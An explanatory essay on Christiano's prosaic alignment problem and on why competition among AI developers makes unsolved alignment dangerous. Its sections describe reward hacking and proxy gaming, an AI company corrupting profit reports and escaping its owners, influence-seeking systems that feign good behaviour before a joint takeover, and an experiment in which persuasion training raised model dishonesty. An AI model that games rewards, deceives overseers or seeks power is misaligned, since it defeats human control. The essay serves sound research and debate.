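# The prosaic alignment problem and the danger of competition among AI developers

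## What is the prosaic alignment problem?

The prosaic alignment problem is the problem of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches human abilities in general and is built with known learning methods and more computing power, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in a post of 19 November 2016. He thought that such a system might well arrive and that nobody yet knew how to align it. He also thought developers who could not align their systems would have to hold them back, while competitors who refused to do so stood to gain. "Prosaic" refers only to the absence of theoretical surprises, and Christiano had in mind systems that would go on to exceed human abilities.

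### Learning, reward and alignment

Machine learning is the practice of getting a computer to do a task by adjusting a program on data, instead of writing out the rules by hand. The program is now usually a neural network, a very large mathematical formula whose internal numbers are repeatedly adjusted during training to give better results. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one, so nobody can be sure in advance which features of the data the network has learned to rely on. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a story from Tom Dietterich about a program in his laboratory that distinguished different kinds of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the program had learned to recognise the bubbles in the slides, which varied in size from day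 to day.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a number called the reward rather than from correct answers. The program acts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. This causes problems when the program can earn a high reward without doing what the developer wants. For example, a developer might train a program to play a video game, using the game's score as the reward. If the program finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will switch to exploiting the glitch and ignore the game, as Taylor and colleagues describe. A weaker program might never find the glitch, so an increase in ability can make the result worse for the developer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, lists a wrong objective of this sort among the sources of accidents in machine-learning systems.

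People use the word "alignment" for several things. Christiano's definition, which he spelled out in 2018, is that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motive, but not its knowledge or skill. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges.

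*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts current uses of the word "alignment" into three groups: AI that reliably carries out the tasks people give it, AI that does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society, and AI that does not pursue undesirable ends of its own. The paper traces the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and to researchers, including Christiano, who worried about AI systems taking control. The choice of definition has practical effects. A language model that invents facts is misaligned under the task-based definition, but for Christiano it may just be a well-meaning assistant that is bad at its job. Fixing the problem also makes the model more competent, and Jha and colleagues point out that people who fear a takeover may object to this unless it comes with specific safeguards.

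Some of Christiano's readers disliked how narrow his definition was. One argued that an AI could sincerely try to help and still do great damage, for example by giving people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or by coming up with philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. A definition confined to motive treats such dangers as failures of competence, which makes them sound less pressing than they may be. Christiano replied that these were separate problems, that people could reasonably disagree about their relative importance, and that he wanted a word for one of them. He also granted that his definition was very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and even less clear what it means for a person to "want" something.

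Such systems could arrive in a unipolar or a multipolar scenario. In a unipolar scenario, one developer, state or AI system holds decisive power. In a multipolar scenario, several of them hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Christiano's post assumes a multipolar world. He discusses agreements between developers and the incentive to break them, which would matter little if one developer could impose terms on the others.

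### A human-level AI with no new theory behind it

In 2016, Christiano gave a fairly concrete picture of prosaic AGI. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could replicate "fast" human cognition, roughly what a person does without stopping to deliberate. He thought that adding some simple machinery for short-term memory, long-term memory and attention might be enough for the system to work at a human level. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, because taking the other known methods past human performance would require new ideas.

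That expectation makes the problem hard. Reinforcement learning needs a number that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit or a game score, but nobody has a formula for what a person actually wants. Christiano's example is a company that consists entirely of software and learns to maximise its profit. With a powerful enough learning method, it might beat human firms at making cheap widgets, but also at extortion, manipulation and influencing government policy. The shareholders might pocket the gains as long as they kept effective control of the computers and the reward signal. But Christiano saw no ready way to make the company represent its shareholders' interests once it had become much more powerful than them or the police.

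An obvious objection is that alignment work should wait, because perhaps nobody can say much about aligning a machine that does not exist, and the people who eventually build it will understand it well enough to align it. Christiano gave two answers to this objection.

The first argument follows from the definition. If developers reached AGI without learning anything fundamental about intelligence, alignment researchers would have no such discovery to draw on. They would learn which method had worked and many details about how to design and train powerful models, and they would finally have experimental data. Having the system in front of them might make them several times more efficient, but he did not believe it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.

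Christiano's second answer is that work on alignment was less advanced than work on prosaic AGI. In 2016, a programmer could already write code that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning. Many approaches to alignment existed, but he said none was "shovel-ready", because nobody knew how to write code that would implement them. Researchers needed some good ideas before they would even know which experiments to run. If prosaic AGI had arrived the next day, the world would have had to manage without an aligned version until a research project of unpredictable length was finished. He guessed that this would probably turn out all right, but thought the chance of a really bad outcome was unreasonably high.

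The argument from the definition seems to me to prove less than Christiano wanted, or at least to leave a gap. The missing idea can't come from a new theory of intelligence, because by assumption there isn't one, but the argument doesn't rule out that years of experiments on working systems could produce it. How much those experiments would help is an empirical question, and "several times more efficiently" was Christiano's guess.

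### Why he wanted the work to start at once

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest single focus of alignment research because the work was tractable and important, and nobody had shown it to be infeasible.

On tractability, he argued that existing alignment proposals barely depended on the details that were still unknown in 2016, such as the exact shape of the network or the tricks that would make its training stable. Any plausible approach that worked for some setting of those details would already have been a big accomplishment. He also put a limit on how much not knowing the details could slow the work. Suppose, as the worst case, that each possible design of AGI needs its own approach to alignment, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely design. A researcher who assumes that design does useful work with probability *p*. Knowing the right design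 in advance would raise the probability to 1, which speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If *p* were 40%, for example, the factor would be 2.5.

A reader asked whether the formula should use the least likely design instead. If a field divides its effort in proportion to the odds, and a design with a 5% chance turns out to be right, only a twentieth of the effort went to that design, and foreknowledge would have multiplied the useful work by twenty. The answer was that the formula describes the first unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. That reasoning holds, in expectation, for a lone researcher. But a whole field has good reason to hedge, as the reader pointed out, so the bound does not apply to it. Christiano's broader point still holds, since he thought that the details most likely to matter were large-scale design choices, and that there were few of them.

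The case for the problem's importance rests on forecasts. Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with lots of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. He also believed that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the family of methods he was now calling prosaic. Asked what prosaic AGI would look like, the same person might have given that family 20–40%. These figures are Christiano's guesses about what someone else would have guessed, so they are weak evidence, but they explain why he was willing to use the methods of 2016 as a model for a machine that might be decades away.

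Two further arguments support giving prosaic AGI the largest share of the field's attention, even at a probability of just over 10%. The first is that the work would still be useful if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, because whatever people built would probably use many of the same techniques and run into some of the same difficulties. The second is that prosaic AGI might arrive soon, in which case alignment work done now matters more. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10–20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as it was if AI came later, because one more hour makes little difference when many other people have put in many hours over a long wait.

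Suppose the chance of AI within 15 years is only one in ten. The factor of ten gives the early case a weight of 1.0, against 0.9 for all the later cases together. So a planner who thinks early arrival quite unlikely should still give it slightly more than half of the attention. Christiano also thought AGI was most likely to be prosaic if it arrived early, since there would have been less time for anyone to discover something deeper. But the case for giving early arrival this much attention depends on the factor of ten, which he said came from simple heuristics.

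He briefly addressed the possibility that alignment would prove very easy, in which case early work on it would be wasted. If so, he said, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now, or at least produce a candidate solution, and then move on.

### MIRI's objection

The most serious opposition that Christiano discussed came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years. He reported that they thought aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible. In their view, the most likely route to an aligned AI is to understand intelligence much more deeply than anyone does today, and people are in deep trouble if they build AGI before they have that understanding.

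MIRI had a research programme to match, which Taylor and colleagues call highly reliable agent design. It sought to work out in general how to design reasoning systems that dependably pursue the objectives given to them. But MIRI had not written off machine learning altogether. The agenda by Taylor and colleagues, itself a MIRI paper, lists eight problems in aligning systems qualitatively similar to those of the day, including how to get a learner to notice that its training examples leave a question open and to ask a person about it. The agenda also sets a very high standard, since the kind of guarantee Taylor and colleagues had in mind was that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

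Christiano replied that nobody was entitled to be confident that solving the problem was infeasible. Such a claim covers every possible approach, including those nobody has thought of. He compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a given computer system, which is also very hard to get right. The existing arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough to compel belief.

Christiano gave other reasons for optimism in an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He expected AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did. They also defined success differently. By his account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Part of the disagreement over whether the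 problem can be solved is therefore about how much a solution must achieve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, raised the objection against Christiano's own research in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He argued that Christiano could answer each difficulty individually, but that each answer seemed likely to make some other difficulty worse, and he saw no concrete set-up in which all of the answers held at once. This is a good reason to doubt a particular scheme, and if many schemes fail in the same way, it becomes a reason to doubt that anyone will find a working one in time. It does not prove that alignment is impossible, and the point about unknown solutions still stands.

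Researchers who returned to the dispute some years later drew roughly this distinction. One complained that nobody had ever given a good argument that prosaic alignment was impossible. Others replied that MIRI had instead claimed the effort was doomed, a judgment about both how hard the problem is and how likely people are to solve it before someone builds AGI. Christiano's 2016 reply works well against the claim of impossibility but has much less force against the claim of doom, because a solution can exist without anyone finding it in time.

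Christiano asked what would follow if MIRI were right. Developers could not build prosaic AGI first and catch up on alignment afterwards, and the world would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He thought this would be extremely important to know. He expected strong evidence of infeasibility to change researchers' priorities and their attitude to AI development. AI researchers would probably need such evidence, he thought, before they moved seriously towards a different way of building AI or started talking seriously about the coordination that hard-to-align systems would require. He therefore considered a convincing failure a useful result and the objection another reason to work on the problem.

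If impossibility is as hard to establish as Christiano says, the strong evidence he hoped for will also be hard to get, and people may still be arguing about whether the next proposal will work after many have failed. Christiano told AI Impacts that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, so he could hope for a clear answer eventually. But that answer may come too late to be much help, since AGI might arrive in twenty years.

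### Does a trained system aim at its reward?

Christiano wrote in the old post that there was no way to use reinforcement learning to interpret and carry out human wishes, as opposed to optimising some easily calculated reward. In 2022 a commenter named TurnTrout objected that a trained system does not aim at the reward. During training, the reward reinforces some of the internal processes that led to an action, which shapes how the system thinks afterwards. What the system ends up wanting, if anything, is a separate question. Well-chosen rewards might therefore produce a mind that carries out human wishes, even though no formula for those wishes exists.

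It is easy to confuse a system's training procedure with its motives. Training may select for behaviour that gets a high reward without producing a system that is trying to get one. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in 2018, when he wrote that it seemed a mistake to equate a system's incentives with the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people do not try to maximise it.

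He accepted the point in 2022 too. He said that when reward is easy to measure, reinforcement learning can find a system that collects a lot of it in situations like those of its training, and that such a system need not be trying to collect it. But he thought there was a huge gap between saying that rewards have unpredictable effects on a system's thinking and saying that people know how to use rewards to get what they want. He did not think anyone knew how to pick such rewards, and he invited people to propose strategies and then argue or demonstrate that they worked. TurnTrout first read the disputed sentence as a claim that no practical method could be found, but later read it as a claim that nobody knew of one, and agreed with that.

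So the premise that the 2016 argument needs still stands, but the danger looks different. A system that wants reward has an obvious motive to seize control of the reward signal, which is why the shareholders in Christiano's example have to guard it. TurnTrout asked about that detail. If training can instill some other aim, guarding the signal may not be enough, and researchers have to find out which aims a given set of rewards produces. TurnTrout still complained that researchers can infer relatively little about what goes on inside a system from how well it scores in training.

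### How the phrase has widened

Since 2016, the phrase has come to describe an approach to research as much as a problem. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* keeps Christiano's assumption that scaling known techniques far enough will produce AGI, and adds that research of this kind is often concrete and empirical, with researchers testing their proposals on existing models. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) covers schemes for the current machine-learning paradigm and leaves out any that would start from a fundamentally different approach to AI. Developers build today's frontier systems in roughly the way Christiano described in 2016, as a large neural network with some simple machinery around it. The network first learns to predict the next piece of a text, then goes through further training, often to reason step by step, and finally gets access to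 tools that it can call repeatedly. However, Christiano expected reinforcement learning to be the main training method and did not foresee how far text prediction would go. His description also fits partly because any technique starts to look prosaic once it stops being new. Dissenters deny that current techniques will lead to AGI, arguing that it may be achievable but will take inventions and discoveries that nobody has made yet and that are very hard to predict. If they are right, the systems now in use are not early versions of prosaic AGI, and the case for studying their alignment rests on Christiano's weaker claim that whatever comes next will share many of their techniques.

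## Why would competition make an unsolved alignment problem dangerous?

Competition makes an unsolved alignment problem dangerous because developers who restrict their AI systems may lose ground to those who don't. Restriction is the obvious way to live with an AI that nobody can align. Christiano made this argument in his 2016 post. He began with the company made of software that learns to maximise its profit, and granted that such a company might do a lot of good at first.

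### The profit-maximising organisation

Christiano called the company a decentralised autonomous organisation, meaning one that runs on computer code instead of managers. Its shareholders benefit as long as they keep control of it, and the public is also fairly safe if existing laws and institutions are strong enough to govern it. Under those conditions, Christiano thought, such organisations would probably benefit humanity even if they reinvested all of their profits. He did not say why, but presumably, as with an ordinary company, selling people things they want is usually a better way to make money than fraud or extortion when courts can punish both.

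Training strengthened only what was profitable. The organisation sold widgets instead of extorting its customers because extortion was unprofitable as long as somebody could stop it. That reason disappears once the organisation is much more powerful than its owners and the police. The shareholders still own it on paper, but they may no longer be able to switch it off or change what it does. They may not be able to trust the profit figures either, since a system that learns from reported profit can also gain by corrupting the reports.

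In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared people in such a world to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates. Somehow the instructions never produce results, and the rich person never works out what is really happening or whom to hold accountable.

Shareholders and police could try to keep up by getting powerful AI of their own, but this only helps if somebody knows how to make it work for them. Christiano thought governments would face the same difficulty as shareholders if they wanted AI to help them govern a world dominated by such organisations. A police system that learns to reduce reported crimes has the same flaw as a company that learns to increase reported profit, because suppressing reports may be easier than preventing crimes.

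### Why an agreement to restrict AI might not hold

Developers could respond by refusing to let powerful systems act on their own, or by handicapping them enough to keep effective control. An investment firm, for example, might let its AI recommend trades but make a person approve each one. Christiano called a universal agreement to deploy only such restricted systems "potentially precarious", because anyone could gain an economic advantage by not fully complying. Some people might also break the agreement on principle, because they would prefer a world dominated by AI to one dominated by humans. If unrestricted systems are very powerful, the temptation to use them is large, and even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority.

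He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. Five days earlier, in *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he had granted that solving alignment only delays the need for global coordination, though he thought alignment was still well worth solving.

One reason developers might defect, even though they risk losing control of their own systems along with everyone else, is that the gains come first. Christiano told Filan that an employee who cares only about good performance reviews can still do a lot of useful work, and that badly aligned AI might likewise be valuable for a fairly long time.

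Developers may also sincerely believe that they have fixed the problem. If a system gets a good score by fooling its overseer about what happened in a given week, the developer can start judging it on how that week's work looks a month later, and the trick stops working. Christiano expected this kind of fix to work on every failure seen so far. The failures that remain are always slower or more elaborate than anything yet observed, so it is hard to persuade a developer that they are real. A developer who is asked to stop will also answer that a less careful rival would do the same thing.

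He thought this excuse would be especially hard to answer if nobody could say what a careful developer should do instead. People sometimes deal badly with risks even when there is an easy solution, but at least then the request is clear. They have much less to agree on when the warning amounts to "be scared, and maybe don't do all the things you are doing."

### The premises

Christiano did not number his premises, but the argument needs five of them:

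1. When powerful AI arrives, nobody knows how to align it.
2. Restricting an AI enough to keep control of it costs performance.
3. Better performance turns into lasting influence, such as wealth, computing power or military strength.
4. Some actors defect and run unrestricted systems.
5. The majority cannot stop the defectors in time.

If all five are true, unaligned systems end up with most of the influence in the world, and people can no longer steer what happens.

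If somebody knew how to align powerful AI without much added expense or loss of performance, developers would not need to restrict it, and a defector would gain almost nothing by skipping alignment. If those burdens, known as the alignment tax, were large, the argument would still apply in a weaker form, because defectors would gain by avoiding the tax instead of the restriction. The argument only requires alignment to remain unsolved long enough for defectors to get ahead.

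The second premise is probably false for many uses of AI. A program that translates documents loses little if it cannot spend money or send emails. Restrictions are a bigger disadvantage where people want the system to act quickly and without supervision. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at a workshop on alignment, Christiano expected AI to do most trading, run most investment firms and fight wars, partly because the decisions would come too fast for people. A general whose system has to wait for human approval may lose to one whose system doesn't. So the argument can still hold if many restrictions are only a small disadvantage, provided that the serious disadvantages are in the areas that decide who holds power.

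Performance might also fail to produce lasting influence. Defectors who spend their profits on luxuries gain little power, and rivals can often copy a new product within a few years. To build lasting influence, defectors have to reinvest their gains and keep earning similar returns as they grow. If their systems depend on the majority's land, factories or workers, the majority will receive some of the gains and can threaten to cut the defectors off.

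The chance that someone defects depends heavily on how many developers there are. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of defecting and they decide independently. With three developers, the chance that at least one defects is about 14%. With twenty, it is about 64%. An agreement can therefore fail even though nearly everyone who signed it is trustworthy. If nobody defects, the other premises don't lead to harm, and people can keep their restrictions until someone solves alignment.

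The fifth premise seems the most doubtful. A small group of defectors is, at first, far weaker than everyone else combined. The majority could seize their computers, refuse to trade with them or threaten them with force, so the argument needs some reason why it doesn't. Perhaps nobody notices the defection, or the defector is a state that others are afraid to confront. The majority might also disagree about whether the unrestricted systems are dangerous, particularly if those systems are making useful products. And some of its members may find it easier to join the defectors than to fight them. If the majority can detect defection early and is willing to act, it will be able to stop a few defectors.

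The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it may be unlikely even if each premise is fairly plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns rough probabilities to the six premises of a related argument. It arrives at about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. A low estimate for one route to disaster doesn't rule out others, and Christiano did not claim that defection was the only one.

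### How quickly could a few defectors catch up?

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any data. Suppose that defectors start with 1% of the world's resources and that the honest majority has the other 99%. The majority uses restricted AI and grows by 20% a year. The defectors reinvest everything and grow at a yearly rate *r*. They draw level after *t* years, when

0.01 × (1 + *r*)^*t* = 0.99 × 1.2^*t*, so *t* = ln 99 / ln((1 + *r*) / 1.2).

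Defectors whose resources grow 30% a year catch up in about 57 years, or in about 9 if the rate is 100%. If enforcement holds their growth to 20% or less, they never catch up. The table also shows the results for defectors who start with 10% of the resources, and how much the majority would have to take from them each year to hold their growth at 20%.

| Defectors' yearly growth | Years to draw level from 1% | Years to draw level from 10% | Share of their resources to remove each year |
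|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | never | 0% |
| 25% | 113 | 54 | 4% |
| 30% | 57 | 27 | 8% |
| 50% | 21 | 10 | 20% |
| 100% | 9 | 4 | 40% |

The defectors' growth rate matters more than their head start. Starting with ten times the resources only about halves the time they need, while raising their growth from 30% to 100% cuts it to less than a sixth. Enforcement gets much harder as the gap in performance widens. A modest tax or a trade embargo might remove 8% of the defectors' resources each year, but removing 40% every year would require something more like a war.

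A fast takeover would not look very alarming in its early years. Growing 100% a year, the defectors would have about 4.5% of all resources after three years, 11.5% after five, half after nine, and 82% after twelve. A majority that waited until the defectors held a tenth of the world's resources would have about four years to stop them before they caught up.

Constant growth rates over several decades are a simplification. The majority could also respond by dropping its own restrictions. It would then stop falling behind, but everyone would be running systems that nobody knew how to align, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

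Christiano described a similar pair of curves to Filan when explaining why AI might transform the economy within a few years. He imagined the output of human labour growing by a couple of percent a year and the output of AI growing by something like 100%. The total barely changes at first, then rises sharply when AI's output overtakes that of human labour. He called the assumption behind the simplest version, that humans and AI are completely interchangeable, "very unrealistic". The same doubt applies to the defectors, because their growth will also slow if their AI still needs people or machines whose supply grows slowly.

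### What makes the situation worse

Christiano listed several conditions that would make the situation especially risky, and most of them correspond to something in the example. Surprisingly rapid AI progress could widen the gap in growth rates and leaves less time to negotiate. If alignment proves surprisingly difficult, the agreement has to last longer. Fragmented development means more actors who might defect and more places to inspect. A tense or dysfunctional political situation makes it harder to reach an agreement and to punish anyone who breaks it. He also mentioned that other things might be going wrong at the same time.

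His list also includes a large "hardware overhang", meaning that the world already has far more computing power than the first powerful AI needs. Someone who finds the right method could run a huge number of copies at once instead of waiting years for new chips, so the defectors might start with much more than 1%.

The conditions can also make up for one another. If alignment research needs ten more years and defectors need 57, a weakly enforced agreement may be enough, but if defectors need nine, the majority has to enforce the agreement seriously from the start. The danger is therefore hard to judge from the state of alignment research alone.

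### How large did Christiano think the risk was?

Christiano still thought people could probably handle the situation, but he objected to how much risk would remain. He wrote that humanity will need to cope reliably with technologies of this kind over the long run, and he did not think it was ready. He saw relatively few plausible ways humanity could irreversibly "disfigure its legacy", so he was extremely unhappy about accepting a significant risk of one of them.

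He gave rough figures in later interviews. He told AI Impacts that failing to align AI would make the future perhaps 10% worse in expectation, though he admitted he had made the number up. He was more confident that the loss was below 50%, and he put it above 10% if AI came soon. In 2021 he gave Filan a figure of 10% or 20%. These figures are averages over all outcomes, including those in which people solve the problem. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

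The figures cover every way misaligned AI could do harm, so they do not show how much of the danger he attributed to competition. They do show that he thought disaster was worth a lot of effort to prevent even though he did not think it was likely. A person who would accept a 10% chance of losing a bet might refuse the same chance of losing everything, especially if early research could make that chance much smaller.

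### Losing control without anyone breaking an agreement

The 2016 argument is about an agreement that a few people break. In *What failure looks like*, posted on 17 March 2019, Christiano described a world with hardly any agreement. People in this world use AI throughout the economy because it is useful, and they lose control of it without deciding to take a big risk.

His account starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder by trial and error, because nobody can quickly check whether the help was good. People already find it easier to pursue measurable goals, and machine learning widens the gap by letting them try enormous numbers of strategies.

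People give their AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A company uses profit as a proxy for value to consumers, and a police force uses complaints as a proxy for crime. The proxies work well for a while, but eventually the most effective way to improve them is to manipulate consumers or suppress complaints. People notice some of these problems and patch the proxies. But as the world gets more complicated, they need AI to do the patching, and that AI is also working towards a proxy.

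Competition makes it hard to leave this path. In *What failure looks like*, some states do slow down, but they rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. This is the 2016 argument, except that the cautious actors are now the minority. Nobody has to cheat, and the fourth premise becomes almost trivially true. Most people may never agree that something has gone badly wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer.

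Christiano also worried about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would score well, because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. He did not know how often training would produce such systems. One concern is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is much more specific. But training changes a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

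Influence-seeking systems could be very difficult to remove once they existed, because giving more power to AI that seems nice makes seeming nice a better way to gain influence. Christiano expected such systems to behave well at first, but to stop once so many failures were happening at the same time that people could not recover. A war or a serious cyberattack might trigger those failures.

In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which might be impossible to recover from but isn't very likely. Wei Dai replied that something like this had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination.

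In his 2023 talk, Christiano agreed that a single misbehaving system would usually get nowhere, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. Joining a takeover makes sense for each system only if the others will join as well. He described two stable situations, much like those before a revolt, in which the systems either all behave or all rebel because each expects the rest to do the same. A shock such as a war could move the world from the first situation to the second, and the easier a joint takeover would be, the smaller the shock would have to be. This explains how a catastrophe could happen without a conspiracy, but it doesn't show that the systems would want to rebel, and Ngo's objection is still strong if many of them don't.

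The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano was describing an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interests. Economists have studied this problem extensively, and Hanson did not think their findings supported Christiano's fear. The comparison is useful, but it may leave out part of the worry. An ordinary employer can go to court or hire someone else. Christiano's scenario becomes dangerous when the same kind of AI also runs the courts and does the work of everyone the employer might hire instead.

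Carl Shulman doubted that the slow drift would last long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would lose nearly all control of the future. Another commenter expected people to solve the problem of proxies more or less by default, by using AI to improve their own reasoning. Christiano told Shulman that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. In the 2023 talk he put the chance of the outcomes he was describing at "tens of percent", and he thought that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance.

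### A test of the proxy step

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested something close to Christiano's example of Bob and Alice. They trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models had become less honest. Some writers use "Moloch" to mean competition that leaves everyone worse off.

The experiment used two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by the language model gpt-4o-mini, chose between them.

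El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they used gpt-4o to look for harmful content in what the models wrote about new products, candidates and articles.

Most of the trained models became more persuasive. A trained model no better than the original would win 50% of the contests between them. The trained models exceeded 50% by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points in elections and by 2.4 to 7.5 points on social media. In sales, Llama gained about 6 points, but Qwen gained almost nothing.

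Dishonesty and other harmful content generally rose as well. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Model and task | Gain in win rate | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
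| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One model output described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

El and Zou summarise the results with more dramatic numbers. For example, they pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback gained it 5.9 points and raised misrepresentation by 14.0%. Their main election figures pair Llama's gain with Qwen's rise in harmful content. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, do come from the same model and method.

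The percentages are also relative changes in small numbers. The 14% rise in misrepresentation means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Even that increase is uncertain, because El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The rise in Qwen's invented figures on social media is much better evidence, since the rate nearly tripled and hardly varied between runs.

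The choice of audience made a large difference. The original audience had short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models still became more persuasive, and populist language and misrepresentation still rose on average. But the average rate of invented figures in election speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

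El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version. The participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness extends beyond the simulated audience, though only 38 people gave valid answers and each judged many pairs. The test did not measure whether participants would have punished a false claim they had discovered. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge, which might make dishonesty less rewarding.

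The experiment moderately supports the claim that training on a measurable proxy can make a model less likely to follow an explicit instruction to be truthful. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Christiano's story. The models were not powerful enough to escape anyone's control, and no developer had to decide whether to cut safety because a rival might. Some of the content that El and Zou count as harmful is also not clearly misaligned in Christiano's sense. An invented statistic breaks the instructions, but a candidate who asks for a compelling speech may be happy with populist language.

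The majority may struggle to stop defectors who can use downloadable models and little hardware. El and Zou also tried to train gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe, though it had no comparable rule against training a model to sell products or attract attention. They still ran the election experiment on the two downloadable models, and each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor. Training a frontier system requires vastly more hardware, which should make defection at that level much easier to notice.

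## How much can safety cost before developers give it up?

Nobody knows how much AI developers would sacrifice for alignment. In a February 2017 post, Christiano asked researchers to aim for a sacrifice close to zero. He pointed out that developers can easily avoid building an unsafe AI, since they can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much they have to sacrifice. He calls an alignment method competitive if it produces systems as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means.

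This is a demanding standard. A competitive method cannot need much more data or computing power, or extra engineering for every new use, and it cannot rule out the techniques that make other systems powerful. A method that works only on networks small enough for people to inspect by hand would fail, however safe those networks were, because larger networks can do more.

Christiano's main reason for demanding competitive methods comes from the defection argument. A developer who adopts an uncompetitive method alone falls behind, so the method only helps if everyone adopts it together. Governments could require this by law, but Christiano thought that enforcing such rules was already "a huge headache" within one country and would be even harder between countries.

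This coordination becomes harder as the cost of alignment rises. A company may not think it worth deceiving an inspector to save 1% by skipping alignment, but it might if it could halve its costs. Christiano expected society to be able and willing to pay something for reliable alignment, so a method that narrowly misses the standard could still be good enough.

Christiano also thought people were bad at estimating these costs in advance. Researchers can often tell that a proposal is uncompetitive, but not by how much. Forbidding a technique may cost nothing if developers stop using it anyway, or an enormous amount if every powerful system comes to depend on it. A researcher who calls the cost acceptable is guessing, and he expected such guesses to be too optimistic.

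### Fixed and proportional costs

Christiano's precise test does allow alignment to use some resources. An alignment method passes if the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and on the extra work of running an aligned system approaches zero as AI becomes more powerful. If a system uses *N* units of resources and alignment takes *A*(*N*) of them, *A*(*N*)/*N* must approach 0 as *N* grows. The table compares three imaginary methods that each use 10% of a 100-unit system's resources.

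| Size of system | Fixed overhead | Overhead equal to the square root of the size | Proportional overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10 units (10%) | 10 units (10%) | 10 units (10%) |
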